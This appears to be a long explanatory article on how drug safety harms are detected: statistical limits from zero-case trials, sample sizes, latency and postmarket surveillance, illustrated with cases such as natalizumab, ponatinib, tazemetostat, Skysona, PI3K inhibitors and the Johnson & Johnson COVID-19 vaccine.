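Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic because it ignores what was known before the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge through Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior estimate with the new data. Suppose experience with similar drugs counts as much as 836 more patients without a case. Adding these to the 164 real patients brings the total to 1,000 and lowers the limit from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. This is reasonable for the fifth drug in a familiar class, but for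 a drug with a new mechanism, the limit would depend mostly on evidence from other drugs.

### When the harm also happens without the drug

Some harms are so rare in ordinary life that a single case is suspicious. Beasley and Tamura's *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards* puts the rate of aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, at two or three cases per million people a year. In a trial with 3,000 person-years of exposure, we would expect fewer than 0.01 cases from causes other than the drug. The FDA therefore regards even a single case with no control group for comparison as a signal of concern, if doctors have documented it clearly and have no other likely explanation.

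Finding no cases is much less informative. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of 6,000 patients who take a drug for six months without any liver failure. That is 3,000 person-years, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at one case per 1,000 person-years. If the background rate is one per 100,000 person-years, the trial can't exclude a hundredfold increase.

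With more common conditions, some cases will occur whether or not the drug causes any. Researchers planning a safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, the risk would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size and a larger group of patients from another period, according to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*.

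Once there is a comparison group, researchers have to distinguish a real increase from luck. Suppose an event affects 1 person in 1,000 without the drug and 2 in 1,000 with it. Researchers usually want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the drug is harmless, and at least an 80 percent chance (called 80 percent power) of detecting the increase if it is real. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives this approximate formula for the number of people in each group:

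$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two risks are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. With risks of 0.001 and 0.002, the top of the fraction is about 0.0235 and the bottom is 0.000001, so each group needs about 23,500 people. Even in a trial of that size, the expected number of cases is only about 24 in one group and 47 in the other.

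The drug in this example harms one extra person in 1,000. If the event never happened without the drug, 3,000 treated patients would probably be enough to see a case. If it happened to 1 in 1,000 people anyway, the trial would need 47,000 people across both groups. At a background rate of 1 in 100, it would need about 326,000, because one extra case per 1,000 people is hard to distinguish from normal variation in the ten expected without the drug.

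Researchers need far fewer people when a drug multiplies a risk many times over. Mehta, Clerk and colleagues (2012), in *Protocol for a drugs exposure pregnancy registry for implementation in resource-limited settings*, calculated the numbers for birth defects, with the same 5 percent level and 80 percent power:

| Background rate | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a tenfold increase |
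|---|---|---|
| 5% | 474 | 19 |
| 1% | 2,515 | 121 |
| 0.1% | 25,471 | 1,272 |

The last figure for a doubling is higher than 23,500 because it includes a small statistical correction. A doubling is easier to detect when the background rate is high, because it then produces more extra cases.

Most trials are far too small to detect a harm, because companies choose the size needed to show a benefit. In *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2024), the FDA statisticians Levin and Soukup describe a hypothetical trial with 500 people in each group and a year of follow-up. Six people on the drug have strokes, compared with two in the control group. The best estimate is that the drug triples the risk, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 40 percent reduction to a nearly fifteenfold increase. Levin and Soukup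 recommend reporting that range instead of "no difference," which a careless reader might take to mean that the drug doesn't cause strokes.

### When the harm comes late

Latency is the time between first taking a product and the appearance of a harm it causes. For example, a drug might cause a harm that never begins before the 24th month. One study of the drug follows 10,000 people for a year and another follows 1,000 people for ten years, so each supplies 10,000 person-years. If neither finds a case, the rule of three gives both the same upper limit of 3 cases per 10,000 person-years, even though the one-year study ends too early to detect the harm.

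The first study could not have found this harm, even with a million participants. In the second, each person spent eight years in the period when the harm could occur, so finding no cases among 1,000 people puts an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the ten-year risk. For a harm that occurs in the first month, the first study is better because it is larger, and finding no cases would put the limit at 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 1,000.

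Person-years are misleading here because they count one person's first year the same as another person's tenth. Levin and Soukup note that a rate per person-year is easy to interpret only if the risk stays constant over time. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* makes the same point about converting such a rate into a patient's probability of harm. The problem gets worse when researchers pool several trials. According to *Literature-based meta-analysis of adverse events accounting for heterogeneous follow-up duration*, trials of cancer drugs often follow patients for different lengths of time, which makes their combined percentages hard to interpret.

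Researchers can also miss late harms by counting only events that occur during treatment. Levin and Soukup consider that method unsuitable for cancers and other harms that take a long time to appear, and say trials should keep following people who stop treatment. They use three trials of roxadustat, an anemia drug, to show how much the choice of method can matter. Analysts who simply combined the trials and counted deaths during treatment found that 10.7 percent of roxadustat patients had died, compared with 12.0 percent of patients on the older treatment. When the analysis kept the trials separate and included all deaths during the study, there were 413 deaths in the roxadustat group and 369 in the other, and the death rate was 17 percent higher with roxadustat.

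Long follow-up also often lacks a comparison group. Many companies collect long-term data in extension studies, in which everyone takes the drug. Such a study can reveal a condition that almost never occurs without the drug, but it can't show whether the drug has made heart attacks more common. Late harms that resemble ordinary illness are especially hard to detect because finding them takes both time and a control group.

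Data from drugs already on sale rarely separate a harm's latency from the number of people needed to detect it, because time on the market and the number of people exposed grow together. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, studied 83 antibody drugs on the US market and found none that had gone more than eight years without a postmarket safety event. The harms may have taken years to develop, or they may have been too rare to detect until many patients had taken the drugs. Hagan and colleagues also suggest that companies may have learned to make safer antibodies, which would leave the older ones with more warnings.

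### The shortest possible wait

For a harm that researchers learn about by observing it in patients, there is a minimum delay:

**Time to knowledge ≥ time to recruit enough people + latency + time to record and analyze the cases**

Suppose a study needs 3,000 people and enrolls 250 a month, so recruitment takes 12 months. If the harm appears after 24 months of treatment and analysis takes three months, the study takes 12 + 24 + 3 = 39 months. The first participants will reach 24 months of treatment before the others, so a few cases may appear sooner, but the last participants won't reach that point until month 36. If the company triples the number of clinics, recruitment takes four months and the total falls to 31. Even if recruitment and analysis took no time, the study would still take 24 months.

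Recruitment is often harder than planners expect. In a Japanese study of statins, which lower cholesterol, researchers wanted at least 18,000 participants but could reach only about 7,000. *A Prospective Stratified Case-Cohort Study on Statins and Multiple Adverse Events* reports that they judged this enough to study the more common adverse events, though it left them much less able to study rare ones. One remedy is a large, simple safety study, which FDA describes as a usually randomized trial that checks a few specific outcomes in many people. Companies mostly run these after approval, but FDA says one may be appropriate earlier if a serious warning sign remains unresolved.

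Researchers can also recruit patients who are more vulnerable to the harm. If it affects 1 in 100 of them instead of 1 in 1,000, 300 of these patients give about the same chance of seeing a case as 3,000 typical patients. But vulnerable patients usually develop the same problem more often even without the drug, so a comparison group becomes more important, and their risk may be a poor guide to everyone else's. There is also an ethical limit to recruiting the people a drug is most likely to injure.

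A study of a given size detects more harms with better methods of finding them. Trial staff often just ask patients whether they have had any medical problems since the last visit. Levin and Soukup recommend more specific methods when researchers have reason to suspect a particular harm, such as asking directly about fractures and recording the date, location and cause. For heart attacks, independent experts can review each case without knowing which treatment the patient received. Hammad and colleagues point out that random errors in classifying cases usually make a drug's effect look smaller than it is.

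The last term, recording and analysis, can be the longest. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) covers 20 very serious reactions to 15 drugs and one medical device. The first report appeared a median of 7.5 years after approval, and warnings followed a median of 7.5 years after that. Bennett and colleagues deliberately chose widely sold products that had injured many people, so these delays are not typical. The first interval also includes any latency, but the second began after someone had published the harm, and no biological process required it. Some doctors had reason to hesitate before reporting, since 11 of 18 who reported reactions described personal or professional consequences, including threats from manufacturers.

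Adding clinics, enrolling vulnerable patients and improving case finding all help researchers collect and recognize cases, but they don't make a case happen sooner. The delay before a harm appears does vary between patients. If it is usually two years but occasionally six months, a very large study may catch the early cases and so detect the harm sooner. A larger study can't do this if the harm never appears before month 24, and researchers seldom know in advance whether there will be early cases.

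### Early markers of harm

The exception is an early marker, a measurement that changes before the patient is injured. Statins occasionally cause severe muscle breakdown, and damaged muscle releases an enzyme called creatine phosphokinase into the blood. Some antihistamines disturb the heart's electrical cycle, which doctors can see on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval before a dangerous rhythm develops. The FDA recommends measuring such markers during development when a drug raises a known safety concern that has a valid marker.

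If a marker changes in the third month of treatment, the study in the example above takes 12 + 3 + 3 = 18 months instead of 39. The harm still begins after two years, but researchers don't have to wait for it. A marker may also reduce the number of people needed, because a small change in a blood test can be common even when the eventual injury is rare.

A marker of harm is a surrogate endpoint for safety, and it can fail in the same ways as a surrogate for benefit. Researchers must first measure it in patients, wait to see who is injured, and check that the marker predicted those injuries. This takes at least one full latency period and many patients. To collect 50 cases of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000, researchers have to follow about 50,000 patients. FDA suggests that companies consider storing blood samples from their large trials, which can reduce the work later. If a harm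 emerges years afterward, scientists can test the old samples for something that distinguished the injured patients. Any marker they find might help with the next drug, but only after the first drug's patients have gone through the latency period.

Even a good marker produces many false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose a test correctly identifies 95 percent of the patients who will be injured and 95 percent of those who won't. Among 1,000 patients, one of whom will be injured, it will probably flag that patient and about 50 others. A doctor would learn little from one positive result, although researchers could learn something if positive results were much more common in the drug group than in the control group.

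How well a method identifies drug harms can also depend on the setting. Hammad and colleagues compare two versions of a checklist for deciding whether a drug caused a liver injury, one for clinical trials and one for use after approval. In trials, where doctors have plenty of laboratory results, the checklist was right in 93 percent of the cases it attributed to the drug. The version for use after approval was right in 25 percent of such cases, though it was reliable when it ruled the drug out.

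A marker checked against earlier drugs may still fail to detect harm from a new one. The new drug might damage muscle without releasing the usual enzyme, creatine phosphokinase, or damage something nobody thought to measure. A normal level of the enzyme is reassuring about muscle breakdown, but it provides no evidence about whether the drug will cause cancer ten years later.

### Watching a drug in ordinary use

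Far more people take a drug once it is on sale than joined its trials. The three main sources of pharmacovigilance data on these people are spontaneous reports, health records and registries.

A spontaneous report is a message from a doctor, patient or company about a suspected side effect. It can describe a problem that no researcher anticipated, and if the condition almost never occurs otherwise, a handful of reports can raise serious suspicion. But the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate a risk from them alone. Analysts often estimate the number of users from sales or prescriptions, but they also don't know how many cases went unreported. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year and regulators receive eight reports of an illness that would normally affect ten of them. The drug appears harmless, but if regulators heard about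 only one case in ten, about 80 people had the illness rather than the expected ten.

Publicity and lawsuits, by contrast, can prompt a rush of reports. Hammad and colleagues therefore treat the reporting rate as only a rough proxy for the true rate of harm. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* describes a way to calculate upper and lower limits on a drug's risk from these reports. The upper limit assumes that patients have, on average, no more than one adverse episode per course of treatment. This assumption is realistic for a vaccine given to healthy people, but not for months of chemotherapy.

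Health-record networks include people who took the drug and had no problems, so researchers can use them to calculate how often a harm occurs. *Statin Induced Myopathy and Myalgia* used a database with more than 50 million person-years. It compared periods when a patient was taking a statin with periods when the same patient was not, which reduces the influence of other illnesses.

Most analyses compare different people, and doctors don't prescribe at random. Patients with advanced diabetes are more likely to receive insulin and more likely to have heart attacks, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks even if it doesn't. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. A painkiller can also appear to cause a heart attack that was already developing, because a patient with chest pain may take one shortly before the attack. Statisticians can adjust for disease severity if the records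 contain it, but many records are incomplete, and hospitals code the same condition differently.

A huge database may also contain few users of a new drug. *The MATEX cohort*, which describes a Finnish population register of births, calculates that researchers could detect a 50 percent increase in an outcome that affects 1 birth in 1,000 if at least a tenth of the births involved the exposure. Few new medicines are used that widely. The records also can't follow patients for longer than the drug has been on the market. Two years after launch, even a network covering every patient in the country includes nobody who has taken the drug for three years, unless they were in a trial.

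Adding comparison patients reduces the number of exposed patients a study needs, but only up to a point. Mehta and colleagues calculated that detecting a doubling of a 1 in 1,000 risk takes 25,471 exposed women with an equal number of unexposed women, or 14,621 with four unexposed women for each exposed one. Even with unlimited comparison data, it would take around 10,000 exposed women.

Registries enroll people who share a treatment or condition and follow them systematically. The World Health Organization's pregnancy registry, which Mehta and colleagues designed, enrolls women at their first prenatal visit, before anyone knows how the pregnancy will turn out. Staff record which medicines the women take and examine the babies at birth. A panel of experts classifies any defects without knowing which drugs the mother took. Because the registry also includes women who did not take the drug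 being studied, researchers can measure the background rate of defects directly.

This produces better data than spontaneous reports, but it is slow and some women drop out. Staff also examine only the surface of the baby's body, so they can miss heart defects. The HIV drug efavirenz shows how long it can take to get a clear answer. By 2012, researchers had enough data on its use in early pregnancy to rule out a tenfold increase in risk, but they needed many more pregnancies to rule out a smaller one.

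## Which harms appeared only after months or years of follow-up?

Researchers often report the same cancer trial twice, once around the time FDA approves the drug and again years later. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two reports for 99 randomized trials that supported approvals since 2006. Such trials have usually followed patients for a median of one to three years by the time FDA decides.

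For each trial, Song and colleagues divided the odds of a severe adverse event on the new drug by the odds in the control group, at both an earlier and a later follow-up. They then divided the later ratio by the earlier one, so a result above 1 means that the new drug looked worse with longer follow-up. The average was 1.095 (95 percent confidence interval 1.038 to 1.156), and 78 of 103 comparisons moved against the new drug. The average shift is modest, though. If half the patients in both groups had a severe event at first, a shift of this size would raise the new drug's rate to 52 percent while the control group's stayed at 50 percent.

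The researchers also looked at serious adverse events, an overlapping category that includes events leading to a hospital stay, lasting disability or death. The average ratio was 1.06, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.17, so the rise could be due to chance.

The reason the new drugs looked worse is less clear. The relative odds rose by 16 percent when trials counted every severe event, whatever its cause, but by only 5 percent, which was not statistically significant, when they counted just the events that doctors blamed on the treatment. Patients often stay on an effective new drug longer than on the older treatment, which leaves more time for any illness to occur and be recorded. Doctors may also mistake a late side effect for an unrelated illness. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a real build-up of toxicity from the effect of longer observation.

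The study had later reports for only 99 of the 329 eligible trials. It suggests that researchers may be less likely to publish updates when the safety results are unremarkable, so the true increase may be larger than the one it found. But leaving out unremarkable trials would normally make the average increase look larger than it is.

The study also provides little evidence about accelerated approval, because 97 of the 99 trials supported regular approvals. Its evidence is about the length of follow-up. For serious adverse events, each extra month of follow-up before the first report was associated with a later rise that was about 1.3 percent smaller, which would come to about 14 percent for an extra year.

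An average can hide a few drugs for which later evidence mattered a great deal. In the cases below, patients or their doctors learned something after approval that changed who should take the drug or whether anyone should take it.

### Harms that build up during treatment

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an antibody for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which immune cells attack the coating of nerve fibers. The drug stops those cells from moving from the blood into the brain. FDA granted it accelerated approval in November 2004 because it reduced relapses by 66 percent compared with placebo over one year, according to FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*.

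Natalizumab had a large safety database for an accelerated approval. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, by Jones and Katz of FDA's neurology division, describes five phase 3 studies with about 4,000 patients. Around 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more, eleven times the number the ICH E1 guideline recommends. None of the patients was known to have developed PML, a brain infection that often kills or disables.

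Within weeks of the approval, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported two cases of PML, one fatal. Both patients were in the confirmatory studies and had taken natalizumab for more than two years, along with another MS drug, interferon beta. The company suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval. A third case later emerged in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. That patient had received only eight doses, at four-week intervals, but had also taken drugs that suppress the immune system, as FDA later noted.

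PML comes from the JC virus, which at least half of adults carry without symptoms. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, describe a chain of events that depends partly on chance. The virus has to multiply, change genetically into a form that infects brain cells, and then escape the immune cells that would normally clear it. Natalizumab keeps many of those cells out of the brain. The details are still uncertain, but the longer the drug leaves the brain poorly defended, the more chances there are for all of these unlikely steps to happen.

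Later figures show that a one-year trial could have revealed little about this risk. FDA's *Safety update on Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2011) put the incidence at 0.3 cases per 1,000 patients during the first 24 infusions, or roughly two years, and 1.5 per 1,000 during the next 12. At the first rate, there would be about a 72 percent chance of no cases among 1,100 patients in two years. If all of them continued for a third year, we would expect about two cases over the three years, and the chance of none would fall to 14 percent.

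A much larger trial could also have caught PML early. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 10,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a case in the first two years, but only 2,000 if the patients were already entering their third year on the drug. Natalizumab's harm was therefore both rare and slow to appear, and the confirmatory studies found it because they kept patients on the drug for longer.

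In March 2006, FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back despite the discovery, because it worked so well against relapses. FDA agreed that June, after MS patients had gone without the drug for about 15 months. It returned with a boxed warning, to be taken on its own and generally by people whom other drugs had failed.

FDA also required the TOUCH program, which enrolls every US patient and prescriber. Before each infusion, staff go through a checklist of symptoms with the patient, and if an answer is worrying, they hold the infusion until the prescribing doctor approves it. If staff don't return the checklist, the company generally doesn't send that patient's next dose. The program tells FDA both how many people develop PML and how many take the drug, which spontaneous reports can't do.

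By February 2011, regulators knew of 102 cases of PML among 82,732 people treated with natalizumab worldwide. By January 2012, the total was 201 cases among about 96,582 people, according to FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012). Cases had nearly doubled while the number of people treated had risen by only 17 percent, largely because more patients had now been taking the drug for years.

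The leukemia drug ponatinib (Iclusig) also looked worse as patients spent longer on it, but doctors already knew when FDA approved it in December 2012 that it could block blood vessels. CancerNetwork's *FDA Warns of Possibly Fatal Blood Clots With Ponatinib* gives the rate of serious arterial clots in the trials behind the approval as 8 percent, and the label carried a boxed warning about them.

By October 2013, the picture had changed. FDA (2013) reported serious vascular events, including heart attacks, strokes and dying tissue in the limbs, in about 24 percent of patients in the phase 2 trial and 48 percent in the phase 1 trial. The median time on treatment was 1.3 years in the first group and 2.7 years in the second. Some of the patients were in their twenties. (These percentages cover more kinds of event than the earlier 8 percent, so part of the increase comes from counting more broadly.)

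Neither trial had a control group, but a third, EPIC, compared ponatinib with the older drug imatinib. The sponsor stopped EPIC that October because too many ponatinib patients had blocked vessels. At the end of the month, the manufacturer suspended sales at FDA's request. In December, FDA (2013) set the terms for the drug's return, limiting it mainly to patients with a particular mutation and those for whom no similar drug was suitable.

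In the phase 2 trial of ponatinib, the rate of new arterial events fell from 15.8 per 100 patient-years in the first year to 3.9 in the fifth, according to figures cited in *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* (Januzzi, Garasic and colleagues, 2022). Some patients had fatal or serious events within two weeks of starting the drug. The share of patients who have ever had an event can only rise over time, even if the danger is falling, so a rising share doesn't show that ponatinib becomes more dangerous with each year of treatment.

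The rate may have fallen because the most vulnerable patients had their heart attacks early and left the trial. Doctors also cut many patients' doses after October 2013, which may have reduced the harm in later years. Either way, much of the harm occurred early. The FDA had approved the drug while most patients were still early in treatment, and injuries continued to accumulate after approval.

The estimated risk also depends on what counts as an event. In a study by Januzzi and colleagues, an independent committee commissioned by the manufacturer reviewed the phase 2 records and confirmed arterial events in 17 percent of patients, while the trial's doctors had reported them in 25 percent. The original search had included vague complaints such as chest pain and cold hands. The company had an interest in the lower figure, which is still about one patient in six.

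Researchers are unsure how ponatinib causes these blockages. *Ponatinib-Induced Cerebrovascular Accident (CVA)*, a report of one patient's stroke, suggests that the drug damages the lining of blood vessels by blocking a growth signal those cells need. If this damage depends on the dose, lowering the dose should help, and later evidence suggests that it does help.

### Cancers caused by treatment

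A cancer usually begins when a cell acquires several harmful changes, and its descendants must then multiply until they cause symptoms or show up in a test. A drug may cause the first change within days, but the disease can take years to appear. Tazemetostat (Tazverik) is a recent example.

Tazemetostat blocks EZH2, an enzyme that helps switch genes off and that some lymphomas depend on. In 2020 FDA granted it accelerated approval for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, and then for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. FDA based the lymphoma approval on how many patients' tumors shrank and how long those responses lasted, in groups with no comparison treatment.

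When FDA approved tazemetostat, it knew that 1.7 percent of patients had developed a second cancer, and the label warned about it. ONS Voice, a news service for cancer nurses, reported at the approval that 2 percent of patients had stopped the drug because of second cancers, the most common reason for stopping. But many people with lymphoma have already had chemotherapy, which can itself cause leukemia years later. Without a control group, nobody could say how many of these cancers tazemetostat had caused.

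The confirmatory trial, SYMPHONY-1, supplied that comparison. Patients with follicular lymphoma received two standard drugs, lenalidomide and rituximab, with either tazemetostat or a placebo. According to the FDA, by March 6, 2026, 18 of the 318 patients on tazemetostat (5.7 percent) had developed a new blood cancer or a closely related condition, and nobody in the control group had. At the rate known in 2020, we would have expected about five cases. Three of the 18 had died, and in 14 the condition had not resolved.

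Most of these patients had taken the drug for one to three years. The earliest case began after 7.5 months, and some began after treatment had stopped.

The independent committee monitoring the trial advised everyone to stop taking tazemetostat immediately. Ipsen (2026), the manufacturer, announced on March 9 that it was withdrawing the drug for all uses. The FDA formally ended the approval on June 22, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug* (2026), a summary of the government notice.

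The mechanism is still uncertain. Some people with blood cancers have mutations that disable EZH2, so blocking the enzyme could plausibly start the same process. Lenalidomide can also cause second cancers. Both trial groups took it, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own, but the combination may be more dangerous than either drug alone. That possibility matters for the sarcoma patients, who took tazemetostat alone for a disease with few treatments. They lost the drug because of cancers in people with a different disease who were also taking two other medicines.

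The cancers took one to three years to develop, but about six years passed between the first approval and the withdrawal. Much of the difference was probably the time needed to recruit patients and wait for enough cases. If a randomized trial had been well under way when the FDA approved the drug, doctors could have had the warning sooner.

Patients who receive the gene therapy Skysona can't stop the treatment when a danger emerges. Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain's white matter in young boys and often kills them within a few years. Doctors remove blood stem cells from a boy, use a modified virus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and return the cells to his body. The virus inserts the gene at many places in the DNA. An insertion beside a gene that controls growth can switch that gene on permanently, and the altered cell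 may eventually cause leukemia.

When FDA granted Skysona accelerated approval in September 2022, it required a boxed warning because three of the 67 boys in the drug's trials had developed blood cancer. The count rose to seven by October 2024 and ten by the summer of 2025. No new boys had joined the trials, so the entire increase came from longer follow-up. Some cancers appeared little more than a year after treatment and others after many years.

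In August 2025, FDA limited Skysona to boys who have no matched donor for a stem cell transplant, the main alternative. A transplant also carries a risk of death, and without either treatment the disease usually progresses. For a boy with no donor, a 15 percent risk of blood cancer may still be worth taking. But his parents would face a different decision than parents did in 2022, when the known risk was under 5 percent.

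### Too few deaths to compare

Some harms start early but take years to show up in the statistics. PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that helps certain blood cancers grow. Healthy immune cells use it too, and patients on these drugs can develop serious infections or inflammation of the lungs, liver and bowel. Between 2014 and 2021, FDA granted accelerated approval to four PI3K inhibitors for slow-growing lymphomas, based on tumor shrinkage in trials with no control group.

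Doctors could see infections and bowel inflammation in these trials, but not whether the drugs' toxicity killed more patients than their effect on the cancer saved. Learning that takes a randomized comparison of deaths, and people with slow-growing lymphoma often live for many years, so a trial may record few deaths early on. Suppose a trial divides 300 patients equally between the drug and a control, and 5 percent die each year. After two years, about 30 will have died. Even if the deaths are evenly split, the 95 percent confidence interval for the treated group's death rate will run from about half the control group's rate to about double it.

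The precision depends on the number of deaths, and the number of patients matters only because it affects how many die. For two groups of equal size, statisticians can estimate how many deaths they need to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given difference. If a drug raises the death rate by a quarter, the calculation is:

$$D \approx \frac{4(1.96+0.842)^2}{(\ln 1.25)^2} \approx 630$$

Few lymphoma trials ever record 630 deaths. Researchers usually have to make do with less and look for the same pattern in several trials.

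Trials of three drugs in this class raised concerns about increased deaths. In 2016, the maker of idelalisib stopped several trials that combined it with other treatments because more patients were dying, many of them from infections. In a trial of umbralisib, the gap in deaths widened with longer follow-up, and the company withdrew the drug in 2022. That June, FDA warned of a possible increase in deaths with duvelisib, based on five-year results from 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukemia or a closely related lymphoma. Median survival was 52 months with duvelisib and 63 months in the control group.

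Despite the 11-month difference, this trial alone can't show that duvelisib shortens lives. The death rate over the whole trial was only 9 percent higher with duvelisib, and the confidence interval ran from 21 percent lower to 51 percent higher. The worry came from results in the same direction with several related drugs, when doctors had expected a drug that holds back cancer to lengthen survival. In April 2022, FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals in this class should rest on randomized trials.

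By early 2024, all four drugs had lost their accelerated approvals for lymphoma. FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of withdrawn accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, shows that umbralisib's approval lasted 16 months, duvelisib's a little over three years, copanlisib's six and a half, and idelalisib's more than seven and a half. Copanlisib was withdrawn after its confirmatory trial failed to show that it delayed the disease's progression, so survival was not the reason for every withdrawal.

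A longer wait before approval would have done little to settle the question if companies had spent it following the same uncontrolled groups.

### What the first cases made predictable

Once enough patients had been harmed, researchers could look for what they had in common. With ponatinib, the dose was an obvious possible cause. The original trial started everyone at 45 milligrams a day. A later trial, OPTIC, included a group that started at the same dose but dropped to 15 milligrams once the leukemia responded. *Dose modification dynamics of ponatinib in patients with chronic-phase chronic myeloid leukemia* adjusted for differences between the patients and found about 60 percent fewer arterial events in the OPTIC group. Patients were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the exact figure is uncertain.

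Januzzi and colleagues also found more arterial events in patients who already had several risk factors for heart disease. This helps doctors choose whom to treat, but patients without these risk factors can also be harmed, since the FDA had seen serious events in some of them.

By 2011, researchers had learned from TOUCH and other records that the risk of PML with natalizumab rose after two years of treatment and was higher in people who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. In January 2012, FDA cleared a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been infected. Among patients who tested positive and were in their third or fourth year of natalizumab, FDA estimated the risk of PML at 11 in 1,000 for those who had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs and 4 in 1,000 for those who had not.

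Later research also used the amount of antibody to estimate the risk of PML. Glenn and colleagues cite estimates that the risk is about 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative, and 1 in 113 for those with a high antibody level after two to four years on the drug. A negative result can be wrong or go out of date. In one study, 11 percent of patients who initially tested negative became positive during treatment.

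Biologists knew in 2004 that the JC virus causes PML and that people with weakened immune systems are most at risk. They knew much less about how often natalizumab would lead to the disease, or how steeply the risk would rise after two years of treatment. The figures in the FDA's risk table came from patients who had developed PML.

The new knowledge may not have prevented many cases. Jones and Katz ended their presentation on the TOUCH program by asking, "Does it really help?" *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* points to only a modest fall in the incidence of PML nearly four years after antibody testing began, even though 84 percent of the cases in controlled studies had occurred in patients with high antibody levels.

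Biogen's researchers read the record more favorably. In *Statistical analysis of PML incidences of natalizumab-treated patients from 2009 to 2016*, Campagnolo, Dong and colleagues (2016) found that the incidence was still rising, but less than half as fast from September 2013 as before. They concede that they can't show why the rise slowed.

Part of the disagreement comes from how incidence is measured. It is the number of PML cases since the drug's launch divided by the number of people who have ever taken it. Old cases stay in the total, so the figure would fall only slowly even if doctors prevented every new case. It can also rise as earlier patients reach their third and fourth years of treatment. Worldwide incidence rose from 1.2 per 1,000 patients in early 2011 to about 3 per 1,000 in spring 2013, and was 3.43 per 1,000 in February 2024. Better patient selection probably contributed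 to the slower rise after 2013, but another reason may be that some patients switched to newer MS drugs.

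## Which harms appeared only when a product reached many people or new kinds of patient?

The blood clots that some people suffered after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine usually began within about two weeks of the injection. The trial was too small to reveal this risk, and longer follow-up would not have helped much, because the company had typically followed participants for eight weeks by the time FDA authorized the vaccine.

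### Three clots per million doses

FDA authorized the vaccine for emergency use on February 27, 2021. It required only one dose and could be stored for months in an ordinary refrigerator, so health workers could use it where a second visit was unlikely. In the main trial, about 21,900 people had received the vaccine and about as many had received a placebo.

On April 13, 2021, after about 6.8 million doses of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 vaccine, FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use. They had reports of six women under 50 with both clots in the veins that drain the brain and a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. During the pause, the agencies warned doctors not to treat this syndrome with heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it could make the syndrome worse. The pause ended on April 23 (Shay,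 Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*).

Six cases were enough partly because Europe had already seen the same problem with AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology. By early April, European regulators had 222 reports of clots in the brain or abdominal veins among 34 million people. According to *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination*, this might still be within the background rate, since brain clots of this kind affect 2 to 16 people per million in a normal year. But most of the 34 million had been vaccinated only weeks earlier, so the comparison with a yearly rate is less reassuring than it looks. The low platelets were the stronger clue, because doctors hardly ever see them together with such clots.

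By the end of the pause, the US had 15 confirmed cases, and by March 18, 2022, FDA had counted 60, nine of them fatal. The Associated Press' *FDA restricts J&J's COVID-19 vaccine due to blood clot risk* (2022) gives the final rate as 3.23 cases per million vaccinations. The six cases known in April 2021 implied a rate below one per million. Some people vaccinated by then had not yet fallen ill, and some doctors had not yet recognized or reported cases.

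With the later rate, we can work out how many cases the trial should have contained:

$$21{,}900 \times \frac{3.23}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.07$$

The chance of at least one case was about 7 percent. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 930,000 vaccinated people to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

The trial did include one case, a 25-year-old man in the vaccine group who had a clot in his brain in the autumn of 2020. The company paused the trial to investigate, found no clear link to the vaccine, and resumed. It became clear only after the cases of spring 2021 that he had the antibodies typical of the syndrome. FDA's reviewers had also noticed slightly more clots of all kinds in the vaccine group than in the placebo group (15 against 10) and asked for monitoring, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

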